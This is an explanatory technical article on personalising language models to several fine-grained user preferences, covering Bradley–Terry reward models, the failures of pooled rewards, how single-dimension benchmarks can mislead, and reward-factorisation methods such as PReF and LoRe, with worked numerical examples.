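# Personalising language models to several fine-grained preferences, and testing whether the personalisation generalises

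## Preferences, dimensions and personalised models

Personalising a language model means fitting its answers to the person asking. It matters because one prompt can have several good answers, and people disagree about which is best. For example, three people might ask "How does a heat pump work?" Asha, a heating engineer, wants the thermodynamics in three sentences. Ben has just moved into a flat with a heat pump and wants about a page, in a friendly tone and without jargon. Chloe is revising for a physics exam and wants the same thermodynamics as Asha, but at length and with some encouragement.

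What these three want differs in length, in technical depth and in warmth. Each of these is a *preference dimension*, one respect in which answers can vary and users can differ. An evaluator divides a dimension into steps, or *levels*, such as terse, moderate and verbose for length. A user's *preference profile* then gives the level the user wants on every dimension, along with the weight the user puts on getting it. The three profiles might look like this, with weights in brackets:

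| User | Length | Technical depth | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | terse (0.5) | high (0.4) | neutral (0.1) |
| Ben | moderate (0.3) | low (0.6) | warm (0.1) |
| Chloe | verbose (0.2) | high (0.6) | warm (0.2) |

Asha and Chloe agree on depth but disagree on length, so knowing one of a user's preferences does not determine the others. The preference weights matter when no available answer fits a user's whole profile. Chloe would much rather get a terse answer than a shallow one, while Asha considers the two faults nearly equally bad.

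A *fine-grained preference* is one that a user states by level, weight or context, rather than only as one of two opposites such as "concise" and "detailed". Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* that an expert and a beginner may want different answers to the same question, and that one person may want different things on different occasions. Dimensions can also interact. In *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a user who normally likes short answers but wants a long one when the answer is highly professional. They observe that most studies nevertheless treat a user's preferences as constant, because changing preferences are complicated to implement.

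Commercial assistants already offer controls of this sort. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* lists warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji, each of which can be set to More, Default or Less. Anthropic's *Configure and use styles* describes preset and custom styles for Claude. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describe how these assistants can also carry a user's preferences from one chat to the next.

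### From choices to scores

Few users will write out a profile with weights. Choosing between two answers is much easier, and most training data on preferences takes that form. A *preference pair* is two answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one a given user preferred. Developers use many such pairs to train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number r(x, y) for how good the answer is. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into that number.

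The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the scores to the choices:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, which can serve as a probability. Suppose a technical answer about heat pumps scores 2.0 and a plain one scores 1.0. The difference is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that the technical answer wins 73 comparisons in 100. Equal scores give 50 in 100, and a difference of 3 gives about 95. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73, since only the difference enters the formula. A reward score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

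Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the user chose the technical answer and 1.31 if they chose the plain one, which leads to a larger correction to the scores.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a trained reward model to change the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. *Best-of-N sampling* uses the reward model without changing the language model. It generates N answers to the prompt and returns the one with the highest score. *Direct preference optimisation*, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, needs no separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected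 answers, raising the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one. It uses the same Bradley–Terry formula, so it relies on the same assumption about whose preferences the scores describe.

### One model for everyone

The reward function r(x, y) has no input for the person who made the choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call information *hidden context* if it affects people's choices but the reward model never receives it. Information about the person is missing because developers combine the choices of many people anonymously. A model trained on everyone's preferences together, with no information about the individual user, is a *pooled model*.

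Suppose that 60% of users always choose the detailed answer and 40% always choose the concise one. A model trained on all their choices together, with a single score for each answer, cannot match both groups. Its best fit is a 60% chance of the detailed answer for every user, which corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This matches the overall split but not the preference of any individual user. If the model is used to predict each user's choice, it picks the detailed answer every time and is wrong for 40% of users. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in general, a model trained on pooled preferences learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by group size.

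Optimising against these scores makes the imbalance worse. Suppose the language model starts out writing detailed and concise answers equally often, and the answers differ in no other way. Best-of-4 sampling then returns a concise answer only when all four candidates are concise, which happens one time in sixteen. Under RLHF, the outcome depends on β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The optimal model multiplies the starting odds of a detailed answer by e^(0.41/β), so β = 1 gives 60% detailed answers, matching the share of users who prefer them, while β = 0.1 gives 98%. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a review of the field, calls this concentration on a few high-scoring answers *preference collapse* and notes that it further amplifies majority views.

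Pooling fails differently when the groups are the same size. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, describe one user who wants a formal answer and another who wants a casual one. Their preferences cancel out, so the reward model scores both answers about the same and gives no guidance on formality. Lee and colleagues conclude that such a model satisfies neither user. That is fair for an even split, but with a 60/40 split, pooling serves the majority well, and an evaluator who looks only at average satisfaction may not notice that the minority is poorly served.

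Pooling is also not quite the same as majority rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with plenty of data and pairs drawn evenly from all the answers, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that here means ranking each answer by its average chance of beating the others. Suppose 60% of users rank a verbose answer first, a moderate one second and a terse one last, while the other 40% rank the moderate answer first, the terse one second and the verbose one last. The verbose answer wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival, for an average of 60%. The moderate answer wins 40% against the verbose one and 100% against the terse one, for an average of 70%, so it scores highest even though most users prefer the verbose answer. If the 40% had instead ranked the terse answer first, the moderate one second and the verbose one last, the verbose answer would have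 scored highest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes more generally that this kind of training has the known defects of Borda voting, including its failure to follow majorities reliably.

Pairs also leave out how much a choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions assistant on its customers' choices. Most customers are well off and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The assistant therefore mentions the grant less often, which helps most users slightly and badly hurts the few who depend on it. The example assumes that people always choose what they prefer. If people with mild preferences chose less consistently than people with strong ones, the pairs would reflect some of the difference in strength.

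The groups in those examples want incompatible things, so at least one has to lose out. An experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues suggests that pooling can fail a group even when the groups' preferences are compatible. They built two groups from a set of film reviews: a majority that wanted positive sentiment and hardly cared about length, and a minority that wanted concise text and hardly cared about sentiment. A short, positive text would have pleased both, but the language model they trained on the pooled reward produced highly positive text without regard to conciseness. The groups were artificial and there were only two dimensions, so the experiment shows that a compatible preference can get lost but provides little evidence of how often this happens with real users.

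### Adding the user to the reward

The obvious remedy is to give the reward function a third input, the user u. Xie and colleagues write the personalised reward as r(x, y, u), and the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ by user u) = σ(r(x, y₁, u) − r(x, y₂, u)).

Different people can now rank the same pair of answers in opposite orders. A simple way to score an answer for each person is to add up the weights of the preferences it meets in their profile above. A terse, technical, neutral answer scores 1.0 for Asha and 0.6 for Chloe. A verbose, technical, warm answer scores 0.4 for Asha and 1.0 for Chloe. The formula then gives the terse answer a probability of σ(0.6), about 0.65, of being Asha's choice and σ(−0.4), about 0.40, of being Chloe's, a pair of probabilities that no single r(x, y) could produce.

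A method can handle opposite preferences and still be unable to represent a fine-grained one. Guan and colleagues describe a user by a stance on each dimension, a number from −1 (against) through 0 (indifferent) to 1 (in favour), whose size gives the strength of the preference. They rate each answer on the same dimensions, multiply each stance by the matching rating and add up the products. If the rating on length rises as answers get longer, a fixed stance can express "longer is better" or "shorter is better", but not Ben's wish for a page and no more. A preference for a middle level needs a score that peaks at that level.

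In practice, u may be a written description of the user, an identifier, or something the system infers from the user's past choices. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) do the last of these in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, inferring a hidden variable for each user from a handful of that user's pairs. Training a separate reward model for each user is rarely feasible because one person supplies so little data. Lee and colleagues count an average of 5.7 conversations per user in PRISM, a widely used dataset of real people's preferences. Most methods therefore share nearly all of the model between users and fit only a small part to each one.

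The *personalisation gain* is how much better a personalised model does than the pooled model on the same users and test items. In the 60/40 example, the pooled model predicts 60% of choices correctly. A perfect personalised model predicts all of them, so the average gain is 40 percentage points, with no gain for majority users and 100 points for minority users. If the split were 90/10, the average gain from a perfect model would be only 10 points. The gain therefore depends on how much the test users disagree as well as on how good the method is, which makes gains from different populations hard to compare.

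### What a test can vary

A personalised model that does well on its training data may only have memorised it, so a test of generalisation has to use new users, topics or preference dimensions. A good result for one of these is not evidence about the others.

Lee and colleagues also test whether the model can fit users whose choices were not used in training. They divide each user's pairs into a small reference set, from which the system infers what the user wants, and a target set, on which they measure how often it predicts the user's choice. They report results for seen and unseen users separately. For an unseen user, the system keeps the scoring functions it learned in training, each meant to capture one style of answer, and works out only new weights for them. The results for unseen users therefore test generalisation to new people, but only along dimensions the system has already learned.

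A test on new topics keeps the same person but changes the subject. For example, a system might learn from physics questions that Chloe likes technical depth, and then have to answer her question about tenancy law. If the result is poor, the system may have failed to carry the preference over, or Chloe may not want technical depth in an answer about her lease. The evaluator can only tell which by collecting her preferences again on the new topic.

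A *held-out dimension* is one that the evaluator uses only for testing. If every training pair concerns length or technical depth, warmth can serve as the held-out dimension, and the test can measure either of two abilities. *Inferring an unseen preference* means guessing how warm Chloe wants her answers from her known preferences on length and depth. This can work only to the extent that preferences on different dimensions are correlated across people. *Adapting to a new dimension* means learning how warm she wants her answers from a few examples or a plain statement, which can work even if her taste in warmth is unrelated to her other preferences.

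## What a score on one dimension does and does not show

A benchmark can be one-dimensional in two ways. In a *single-dimension benchmark*, users differ on only one preference dimension, such as length, or the evaluator tests several dimensions separately. A general quality benchmark does not represent individual users, and ranks all answers or models on one scale. A model can do well on general quality while ignoring the user, but to do well on a length benchmark it has to treat users differently, even if length is the only preference it gets right.

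### Profiles the test never reaches

Suppose an evaluator picks five dimensions and divides each into five levels. Ignoring weights, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible profiles. If the evaluator starts from a default profile and changes one dimension at a time, the test covers 21 profiles (the default plus four other levels on each of five dimensions), less than 1% of the total.

A test that varies one dimension at a time misses some ordinary profiles. The heat-pump example has three dimensions with three levels each, which gives 27 profiles. If the default is moderate length, medium depth and neutral warmth, the test covers only 7 of them. It leaves out Asha and Ben, who each differ from the default on two dimensions, and Chloe, who differs on all three.

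Counting profiles can overstate the problem. If each preference changed the result by a fixed amount, regardless of the user's other preferences, the evaluator could calculate all 3,125 results from the 21 by addition. The coverage argument is therefore only as strong as the reasons to think preferences affect one another.

### When one preference depends on another

Guan and colleagues' user, who likes short answers except when the content is highly professional, is an example of preferences that do. Suppose this user would rate four answers out of 10 as follows:

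| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8 | 5 |
| Technical | 4 | 9 |

An evaluator who starts from the short, plain answer finds that making it longer lowers the user's rating by 3 points and making it technical lowers it by 4. If the two losses simply added, the long, technical answer would be rated 1, but it is the user's favourite, with a rating of 9. The 8-point difference is the *interaction* between the two preferences. More data on the other three answers would not reveal it, because their ratings are compatible with any rating of the long, technical answer.

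With five dimensions of five levels each, a one-at-a-time test uses 21 profiles, just enough to estimate the default and 20 separate effects. It provides no data on the 160 additional unknowns from interactions between pairs of dimensions.

The size of such interactions in practice is less certain. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, looked for them in about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They tested all ten pairings of five formatting features, including bold text, headers and lists, and found no interaction that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. This gives some support to testing dimensions one at a time. But they pooled everyone's votes, so opposite interactions in different people would have cancelled out, and formatting is a narrow set of preferences.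 They did find a difference between settings, with bold text associated with 30% higher odds of winning when the user voted after one question but only 7% higher odds in longer conversations.

### Short or simple?

A high score on a length benchmark may not show that a model has learned a user's length preference, because short answers also tend to be simple, with less room for technical detail. Suppose Dan wants short answers and has no preference about technical depth, and every pair in the benchmark contrasts a short, simple answer with a long, technical one. A model that has learned that Dan likes short answers and a model that has learned that he likes simple ones will both choose correctly every time. Pairs 1 and 2 below come from the benchmark, while pairs 3 to 5 distinguish the two models.

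| Pair | Answer A | Answer B | Dan's choice | "Short" model | "Simple" model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | short, simple | long, technical | A | A | A |
| 2 | long, technical | short, simple | B | B | B |
| 3 | short, technical | long, simple | A | A | B |
| 4 | short, simple | long, simple | A | A | guesses |
| 5 | short, simple | short, technical | either | either | A |

Both models score 100% on the benchmark. On pairs like 3, the "simple" model is always wrong, and on pairs like 4 it does no better than chance. Pairs like 5 have no right answer, but a model that always picks the simple one has learned a preference that Dan does not have.

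A few separating pairs in a large test will hardly affect the average. If one pair in ten is like pair 3 and the rest are like pairs 1 and 2, the "simple" model still scores 90%, so the evaluator has to report the score on the separating pairs on its own. The training data also need separating pairs, because without them Dan's recorded choices fit both explanations equally well.

Features overlap heavily in real votes. Zilinskas and colleagues estimated how each formatting feature changed an answer's odds of winning, after allowing for which models wrote the answers. When they considered lists alone, an answer with one standard deviation more of them than its rival had 16.8% higher odds of winning. That figure fell to 6.6% when they added the other four formatting features, and to 1.7%, too small to distinguish from zero, when they also added length and measures of vocabulary and sentence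 structure. An evaluator who looked only at lists would have attributed to them an effect that came from a general preference for longer and more heavily formatted answers.

Confounding does more harm once developers optimise a model for the score. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model by RLHF and subtracted a penalty for length from its reward. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions, which a check on length alone would have missed. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed about the same. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was the cause.

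Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot distinguish a real fix from one that shifts the problem to a correlated feature, even if the evaluator knows how good every answer is. The evaluator has to measure more than the target feature, and do so on answers the retrained model produces. None of the 30 published fixes they surveyed included that evidence. They studied bias in reward models rather than users' tastes, but a developer could add a user's wish for brevity to the reward in much the same way.

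### Telling two groups apart

Many tests use preset opposites, as P-SOUPS does with concise and informative answers. A model can then do well by working out which of two groups a user belongs to and applying that group's rule. Suppose that half the users want concise answers and half want detailed ones, and that each chooses in line with their group 80% of the time. Going by the majority of a user's five past choices identifies the right group for 94% of users. A model that makes only this either-or guess about each user correctly predicts 77% of new choices, close to the best possible score of 80%.

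Ben wants one page and no more, so he belongs to neither group. If the test contains only terse and verbose answers, none of them suits him, and the evaluator cannot tell whether the model would stop at a page. Weights also have no effect, because they matter only when preferences conflict, and no other dimension varies here.

### One scale for everybody

The best-known general ranking comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into one score per model. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) presents evidence that the votes do not fit a single score per model, although nobody can tell from the Arena data whether this is because voters differ or because some models resemble one another.

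Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, tested how well the overall ranking fits individual people. They ranked the models separately for each of the 115 users, out of 13,383, who had cast at least 25 votes, using only that person's votes. They then computed the rank correlation between each personal ranking and the overall one. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores and 0.43 with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which players gain or lose points after each game. They conclude that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

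The users cast too few votes to support that. They averaged 59 queries each across 20 models, so each model came up about six times per user, and only two or three times for a user with 25 votes. Suppose all the users had identical tastes and the models' true win rates had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A win rate based on six votes has a sampling error of about 20 points, so a personal ranking would correlate with the true one at about 15/√(15² + 20²) = 0.6. If the standard deviation were 10 points, the correlation would be 0.45. Both standard deviations are assumptions, but they suggest that the Elo result of 0.43 may not be far below what complete agreement would produce.

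The Bradley–Terry result is harder to interpret. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley–Terry scores capture individual tastes that Elo smooths towards the aggregate. But as they describe the method, a user's Elo ratings change only with that user's votes, so the aggregate cannot affect them. If personal tastes were unrelated to the overall ranking, the Elo correlation should also have been near zero.

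Sparse data are a likelier explanation. A model that wins its only two comparisons has no finite best Bradley–Terry score, because a higher score always fits the data better. Finite estimates usually exist when there are few competitors and many comparisons for each pair, according to *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014), but here there were about 59 votes across 190 possible pairs of models. Sparse votes affect Elo less, since one vote moves a rating by at most 32 points. Elo ratings are also noisy because they depend on the order of the votes (*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, 2026), but that noise should lower the correlation rather than raise it. It is unclear whether sparse votes explain the whole drop from 0.43 to 0.04, but either way 0.04 is not a usable estimate of how much people disagree.

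The confidence interval around it, from −0.01 to 0.10, shows only how precisely the study measured the average across users. If the individual rankings are noisy, that average can be precise and still far too low. A better check would be to rank the models twice for each user, once from each half of that user's votes. If the two rankings disagree with each other, their disagreement with the overall ranking is weak evidence of a real difference in preferences.

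Gârbacea and colleagues also predicted users' Elo ratings from the topics and style of their prompts, with 35% less error than predicting the average for everyone. That would be a sign of real differences between people. However, they measured the improvement on the same 18 users they had used to choose the prediction model's design, so the figure is probably too high.

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) gives better evidence that tastes differ. It uses about 115,000 Arena votes to estimate how widely tastes vary across the population, rather than to rank models for each person. For an estimated 53% of users, the best of ten models is not the one that is best for the average user. The average user slightly prefers an answer with a table, but 42% would rather have the same answer without one. Tastes in length are more uniform, with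 only 9% preferring shorter answers.

Fradkin and colleagues note that, because they treat each vote as independent, they cannot separate lasting differences between people from changes in one person's taste between votes. They also simulated a system that learns a user's tastes from comparisons, starting with full knowledge of how tastes vary in the population. After 10 comparisons, it had closed 29% of the gap between giving the user the average user's favourite answer and giving them their own favourite. After 40, it had closed 58%. A ranking of 20 models from 25 votes, made without that knowledge of the population, is bound to be rough.

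When users' tastes differ, a benchmark can try to separate how well an answer suits a particular user from its general quality. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write two answers to each question, one covering the points that mattered to a particular user and one avoiding them. Human raters gave the tailored answers about 4.9 out of 5 on the user's own criteria and the untailored answers about 1.5, but rated both highly for accuracy. The best reward model chose the tailored answer 75.94% of the time in its best subject area.

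The reward model had no information about the user, so its above-chance scores do not show personalisation. Ma and colleagues attribute them to overlap between what these users wanted and what people want in general. The raters also found the rejected answers less helpful than the chosen ones, at about 4.4 against 4.9, which gives a model that judges only general quality another way to tell them apart. On a benchmark like this, an evaluator should count as personalisation only the improvement a model makes when it is told about the user.

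### Several dimensions in training, one in the test

A method can handle several dimensions in training and still face only a general quality test. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, introduced λ-DPO, which extends direct preference optimisation from pairs to lists of candidate answers. Their training data rate each answer on four dimensions, which they label helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and fluency. Each dimension k yields a set of target probabilities pₖ(y | x) over the candidate answers to a prompt. The method mixes them with weights λₖ that add up to 1:

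p_λ(y | x) = λ₁p₁(y | x) + λ₂p₂(y | x) + λ₃p₃(y | x) + λ₄p₄(y | x)

If an answer has a probability of 0.8 for honesty and 0.3 for helpfulness, and each dimension has half the weight, its target is 0.55. Training draws the weights at random and moves the model's own preferences among the candidates towards the resulting targets. Sun and colleagues say a user can later get a different balance by changing λ, without retraining.

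Sun and colleagues did not test that. They measured accuracy on six standard benchmarks, such as MMLU (exam questions) and MathQA, where the right answer is the same for everybody. λ-DPO beat ordinary DPO on all four models they tried, by 1.0 to 4.8 points on average. But when they trained a model on a single dimension, its average accuracy was between 45.5% and 45.8% whichever dimension they chose. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual honesty, the model trained for honesty scored lowest of the four single-dimension models, though by a trivial margin. Accuracy on these benchmarks barely depends on which preference a model has learned. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy is a proxy for alignment and does not fully capture real use, including users whose preferences change.

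Changing the weights, λ, and measuring the answers might have exposed a more basic problem, which is that the model may not respond to the weights at all. In the published formula, the model's probabilities depend on the prompt but not on λ. The training penalty is linear in the weights, so averaging it over evenly drawn random weights is the same as training with equal weights. Unless the model receives λ in some way that the formula omits, training produces a single compromise between the four dimensions, and a user cannot ask for a different one.

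### What single-dimension tests are good for

Single-dimension tests are still worth running, partly because they take little work. With 50 prompts per profile, an evaluator has 1,050 answers to check for the 21 profiles, compared with 156,250 for all 3,125, and can check length with a word count. The tests are also controlled, so if the evaluator changes only the requested length and the answers also turn colder, the length request must have caused the change in tone.

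A failure on one dimension is more informative than a success. If a model gives Asha long answers when she asks only for brevity, it is unlikely to do better when she also wants technical answers. The evaluator also knows what went wrong, whereas a poor result after five simultaneous changes could have many explanations.

Changing one dimension at a time saves less than it seems to. In the 1,050-answer test, each level of length other than the default gets 50 answers. If all five dimensions varied at random in every answer, each level would get about 210, because every answer would provide evidence on all five dimensions. Changing one dimension at a time makes most sense when preferences simply add up and the results are not very noisy.

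Suppose a personalised model correctly predicts 85% of choices on a length benchmark and the pooled model correctly predicts 60%. If the test pairs separate length from the features that usually accompany it, the evaluator can claim that the personalised model is 25 percentage points better at predicting choices about length. This claim applies to prompts like those in the test, the levels of length it included, and users whose other preferences are at the default. If the pairs do not separate those features, the evaluator can claim only that the personalised model is better at predicting choices about length or something that varied with it in these pairs.

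## How models are fitted to several preferences of one user

Chloe wants long answers, technical depth and encouragement. A system that has learned these three preferences still needs a way to combine them, especially when no answer can satisfy them all. The main methods make different assumptions about how preferences combine, and tests should check for cases where those assumptions fail.

### A profile in the prompt

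The simplest method is to describe the user in the prompt and leave the model's parameters unchanged. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) say in *PRISM-X* that most deployed assistants work this way. They tried two kinds of description on people from the PRISM dataset. One gave only demographic facts, such as age, gender and employment. The other added a short profile that GPT-4o had written from the person's stated preferences, past conversations and ratings. The model has to process the description again for every answer, and in their experiment prompting used 38 times more tokens than fine-tuning.

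The prompt can also contain the user's past choices. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes this as a widely used way to personalise a reward model, and proposes encoding the choices in the model's parameters instead, so that the model doesn't have to process them again for every answer it scores.

A written profile doesn't require a fixed rule for combining preferences. It can include an exception ("brief, except on medical questions") or a middle level ("about a page"), which the language model interprets. But the developer has little control over the interpretation. Even if Chloe's profile gives depth three times the weight of length, the model may still sacrifice depth first. A test should therefore include conflicting preferences and check separately whether the model follows each one.

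An early test found that prompting was a weak way to fit a model to several preferences at once. In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) built a dataset, P-SOUPS, with three dimensions of preference and two opposite options on each. An answer could be written for a primary-school pupil or a PhD student, be concise or very informative, and be friendly or unfriendly, which gives eight combinations. When they put a user's three preferences in the prompt of Tulu-7B, a small open model, it beat the same model without them in only 54% of decided comparisons with GPT-4 as judge, and 53% with human judges. Current models follow instructions much better than Tulu-7B, so the result is a reason to test prompting rather than to rule it out.

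### Adding up base rewards

Reward factorisation replaces the model's interpretation with an explicit formula. Two versions of it are PReF, from Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, and LoRe, from Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*. Both write a user's reward as a weighted sum:

r_u(x, y) = λ_{u,1}φ₁(x, y) + λ_{u,2}φ₂(x, y) + … + λ_{u,K}φ_K(x, y)

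The *base rewards* φ₁ to φ_K are scores that a single network computes from the prompt and the answer. All users share them, and only the K weights λ differ between users. As before, the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two answers' rewards into the probability that the user prefers one to the other.

Suppose the base rewards measure brevity, formality and warmth, and a user weights them 1.0, −0.5 and 0.2. Answer A is briefer than answer B, but more formal and less warm.

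| Base reward | User's weight | A's score minus B's | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Formality | −0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Warmth | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Total | | | 0.2 |

The model predicts that the user will choose A with probability σ(0.2), or about 0.55. If the two answers were equally formal, the total would be 0.7 and the probability about 0.67. The formula assumes that a gain on one preference makes up for a loss on another at a fixed rate. For this user, one unit of brevity offsets two units of formality, however formal the answer already is. Someone who rejects every very formal answer, no matter how short, does not fit that pattern, so a test should include pairs with both small and large trade-offs.

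The example works in PReF but not in LoRe, where a user's weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. LoRe would need a separate base reward for informality. These limits also make each user's reward a weighted average of the base rewards, so LoRe cannot represent a taste more extreme than the base rewards.

**Learning the base rewards.** Shenfeld and colleagues arrange the training choices in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. They get an initial estimate of the base rewards and the weights from singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a large table with a few underlying patterns. They then adjust both to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights. Without the initial estimate, results varied much more between training runs.

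The resulting base rewards have no names, and they need not match an evaluator's dimensions. If training mixed brevity and formality into two new base rewards and changed everyone's weights to compensate, every prediction would stay the same. An evaluator therefore cannot tell from a user's weights what that user prefers until the base rewards have been interpreted. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 label the main directions afterwards, which produced labels such as "Informal vs. Formal".

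**Learning a new user's weights.** For a new user, PReF estimates only the weights, by ordinary logistic regression. It saves effort by asking the user about the pair whose outcome is most uncertain given the answers so far. If d is the list of differences between two answers' base rewards, the uncertainty is proportional to

√(dᵀH⁻¹d), where H = cI + Σ p(1 − p)ddᵀ.

The sum runs over the comparisons the user has already made, p is the predicted probability of each choice, I is the identity matrix and c is the strength of the penalty on large weights. H therefore measures how much the system has learned in each direction. Suppose there are two base rewards, brevity and warmth, and c is 0.25. The user has compared five pairs that differed by one unit of brevity but had equal warmth, with p close to 0.5 each time. The entry in H for brevity is then 0.25 + 5 × 0.25 = 1.5, and the entry for warmth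 is 0.25. The uncertainty would be √(1/1.5), or about 0.8, for another brevity pair and √(1/0.25), or 2, for a warmth pair, so the system shows the user a warmth pair next. With this procedure, 15 comparisons were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

**Choosing how many base rewards to use.** More base rewards can describe finer differences between users, but each one adds a weight that the system has to estimate for every user. The eigenvalues of the table of choices can guide the choice of number, because they show how much of the variation each successive pattern explains. If they were 30, 18, 11, 8, 6, 5, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, the sharp drop after the sixth, called the *elbow*, would suggest using six. On PRISM, Shenfeld and colleagues found an elbow near six, and accuracy improved little beyond six base rewards when each user supplied 40 comparisons. Bose and colleagues instead try several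 numbers between 2 and 50 and keep the one that predicts best on held-out data.

Six is not an estimate of how many preferences people have, because Shenfeld and colleagues filled the table with choices by *simulated users*, language models told to choose as a described person would. They did this because PRISM's participants rarely judged the same answers. The elbow can also hide minority preferences. A dimension that matters to only 2% of users explains little of the overall variation, so it may fall beyond the elbow even if those users care about it more than anything else.

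### What the results for PReF and LoRe show

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 84 simulated users with two preferences each, such as concise and formal, drawn from seven dimensions, each with two opposites. Every pair of preferences appeared once, so each held-out user had a combination that no training user had. After 20 comparisons from a new user, PReF scored 85%, against 80% for Poddar and colleagues' method. The paper describes this measure as a win rate in one place and as accuracy at ranking answers in another. The result is some evidence that weighted sums generalise to new combinations. But each simulated user's instruction only named two preferences, with no exceptions or middle levels, so the test favoured a method that adds preferences up.

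Another test of PReF used 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers. The system learned each volunteer's weights from 15 choices. The volunteer then made 15 more choices, each between a personalised answer and GPT-4o's default. The personalised answers won 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). To produce them, the system had GPT-4o revise its default answer in many styles, then picked the version that scored highest for that volunteer. Volunteers may have preferred some of these revisions to the default regardless of whose weights were used to pick them. Giving each volunteer some answers picked with another person's weights would have separated that effect from personalisation.

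PReF also did better than written profiles on PRISM. Answers generated with system prompts that the participants had written won 61.9% of comparisons against non-personalised answers, while PReF's answers won 76.7% after five choices and 80.2% after ten. However, simulated users made those choices, and a language model also judged the answers. PReF may therefore have learned patterns specific to the simulation, which the participants' own prompts could not describe.

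On PRISM, which records choices by real people, LoRe predicted 71% of new users' other choices from fewer than four examples each, compared with 61% for a pooled model. On a dataset of human judgements of summaries, LoRe had 50 examples per new user. Its gain over the pooled model there fell from 6.2 percentage points when each training user supplied 100 comparisons to 2.4 points with 150, mainly because the pooled model improved. Part of the larger gain may therefore be due to a poorly trained pooled model rather than differences in taste.

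Bose and colleagues report their highest accuracy, up to 96%, on simulated users from the PersonalLLM dataset. Each simulated user's choices follow a weighted sum of the scores from ten reward models, which is the formula LoRe assumes. The result shows that LoRe can recover such weights when they exist, but it is no evidence that people's preferences follow such a sum.

Lee and colleagues object that both methods estimate each user's weights without drawing on patterns among other users, and treat the estimate as exact. If a few comparisons in the worked example show only that the weight on formality is between −0.9 and −0.1, the predicted probability that the user picks answer A could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.65. PReF does use this uncertainty to choose its questions, but not to score answers.

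### Exceptions and middle levels

A fixed weight on a base reward for brevity, b(y), cannot represent the preferences of a user who wants brief answers except on medical questions. Because b(y) depends only on the answer, a positive weight favours brief answers to every question, and a negative weight favours long ones to every question.

A base reward that also depends on the prompt solves the problem. Let m(x) be 1 for a medical question and 0 for any other. With weights of 1 and −2 on the base rewards b(y) and m(x)b(y), the user's reward is

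r(x, y) = b(y) − 2m(x)b(y).

This equals b(y) on non-medical questions and −b(y) on medical ones. In LoRe, which does not allow negative weights, the user could put half the weight on "brief when the question is not medical" and half on "long when the question is medical".

The networks in PReF and LoRe take both the prompt and the answer as input, so in principle they can learn such a base reward, but only if the training data include medical questions and users who disagree about how long the answers should be. The new user must also compare answers to both medical and general questions. Otherwise PReF's penalty on large weights pulls the weight on m(x)b(y) towards zero, and the system predicts no exception for this user. An evaluator who fits and tests the weights only on general questions will not see the error.

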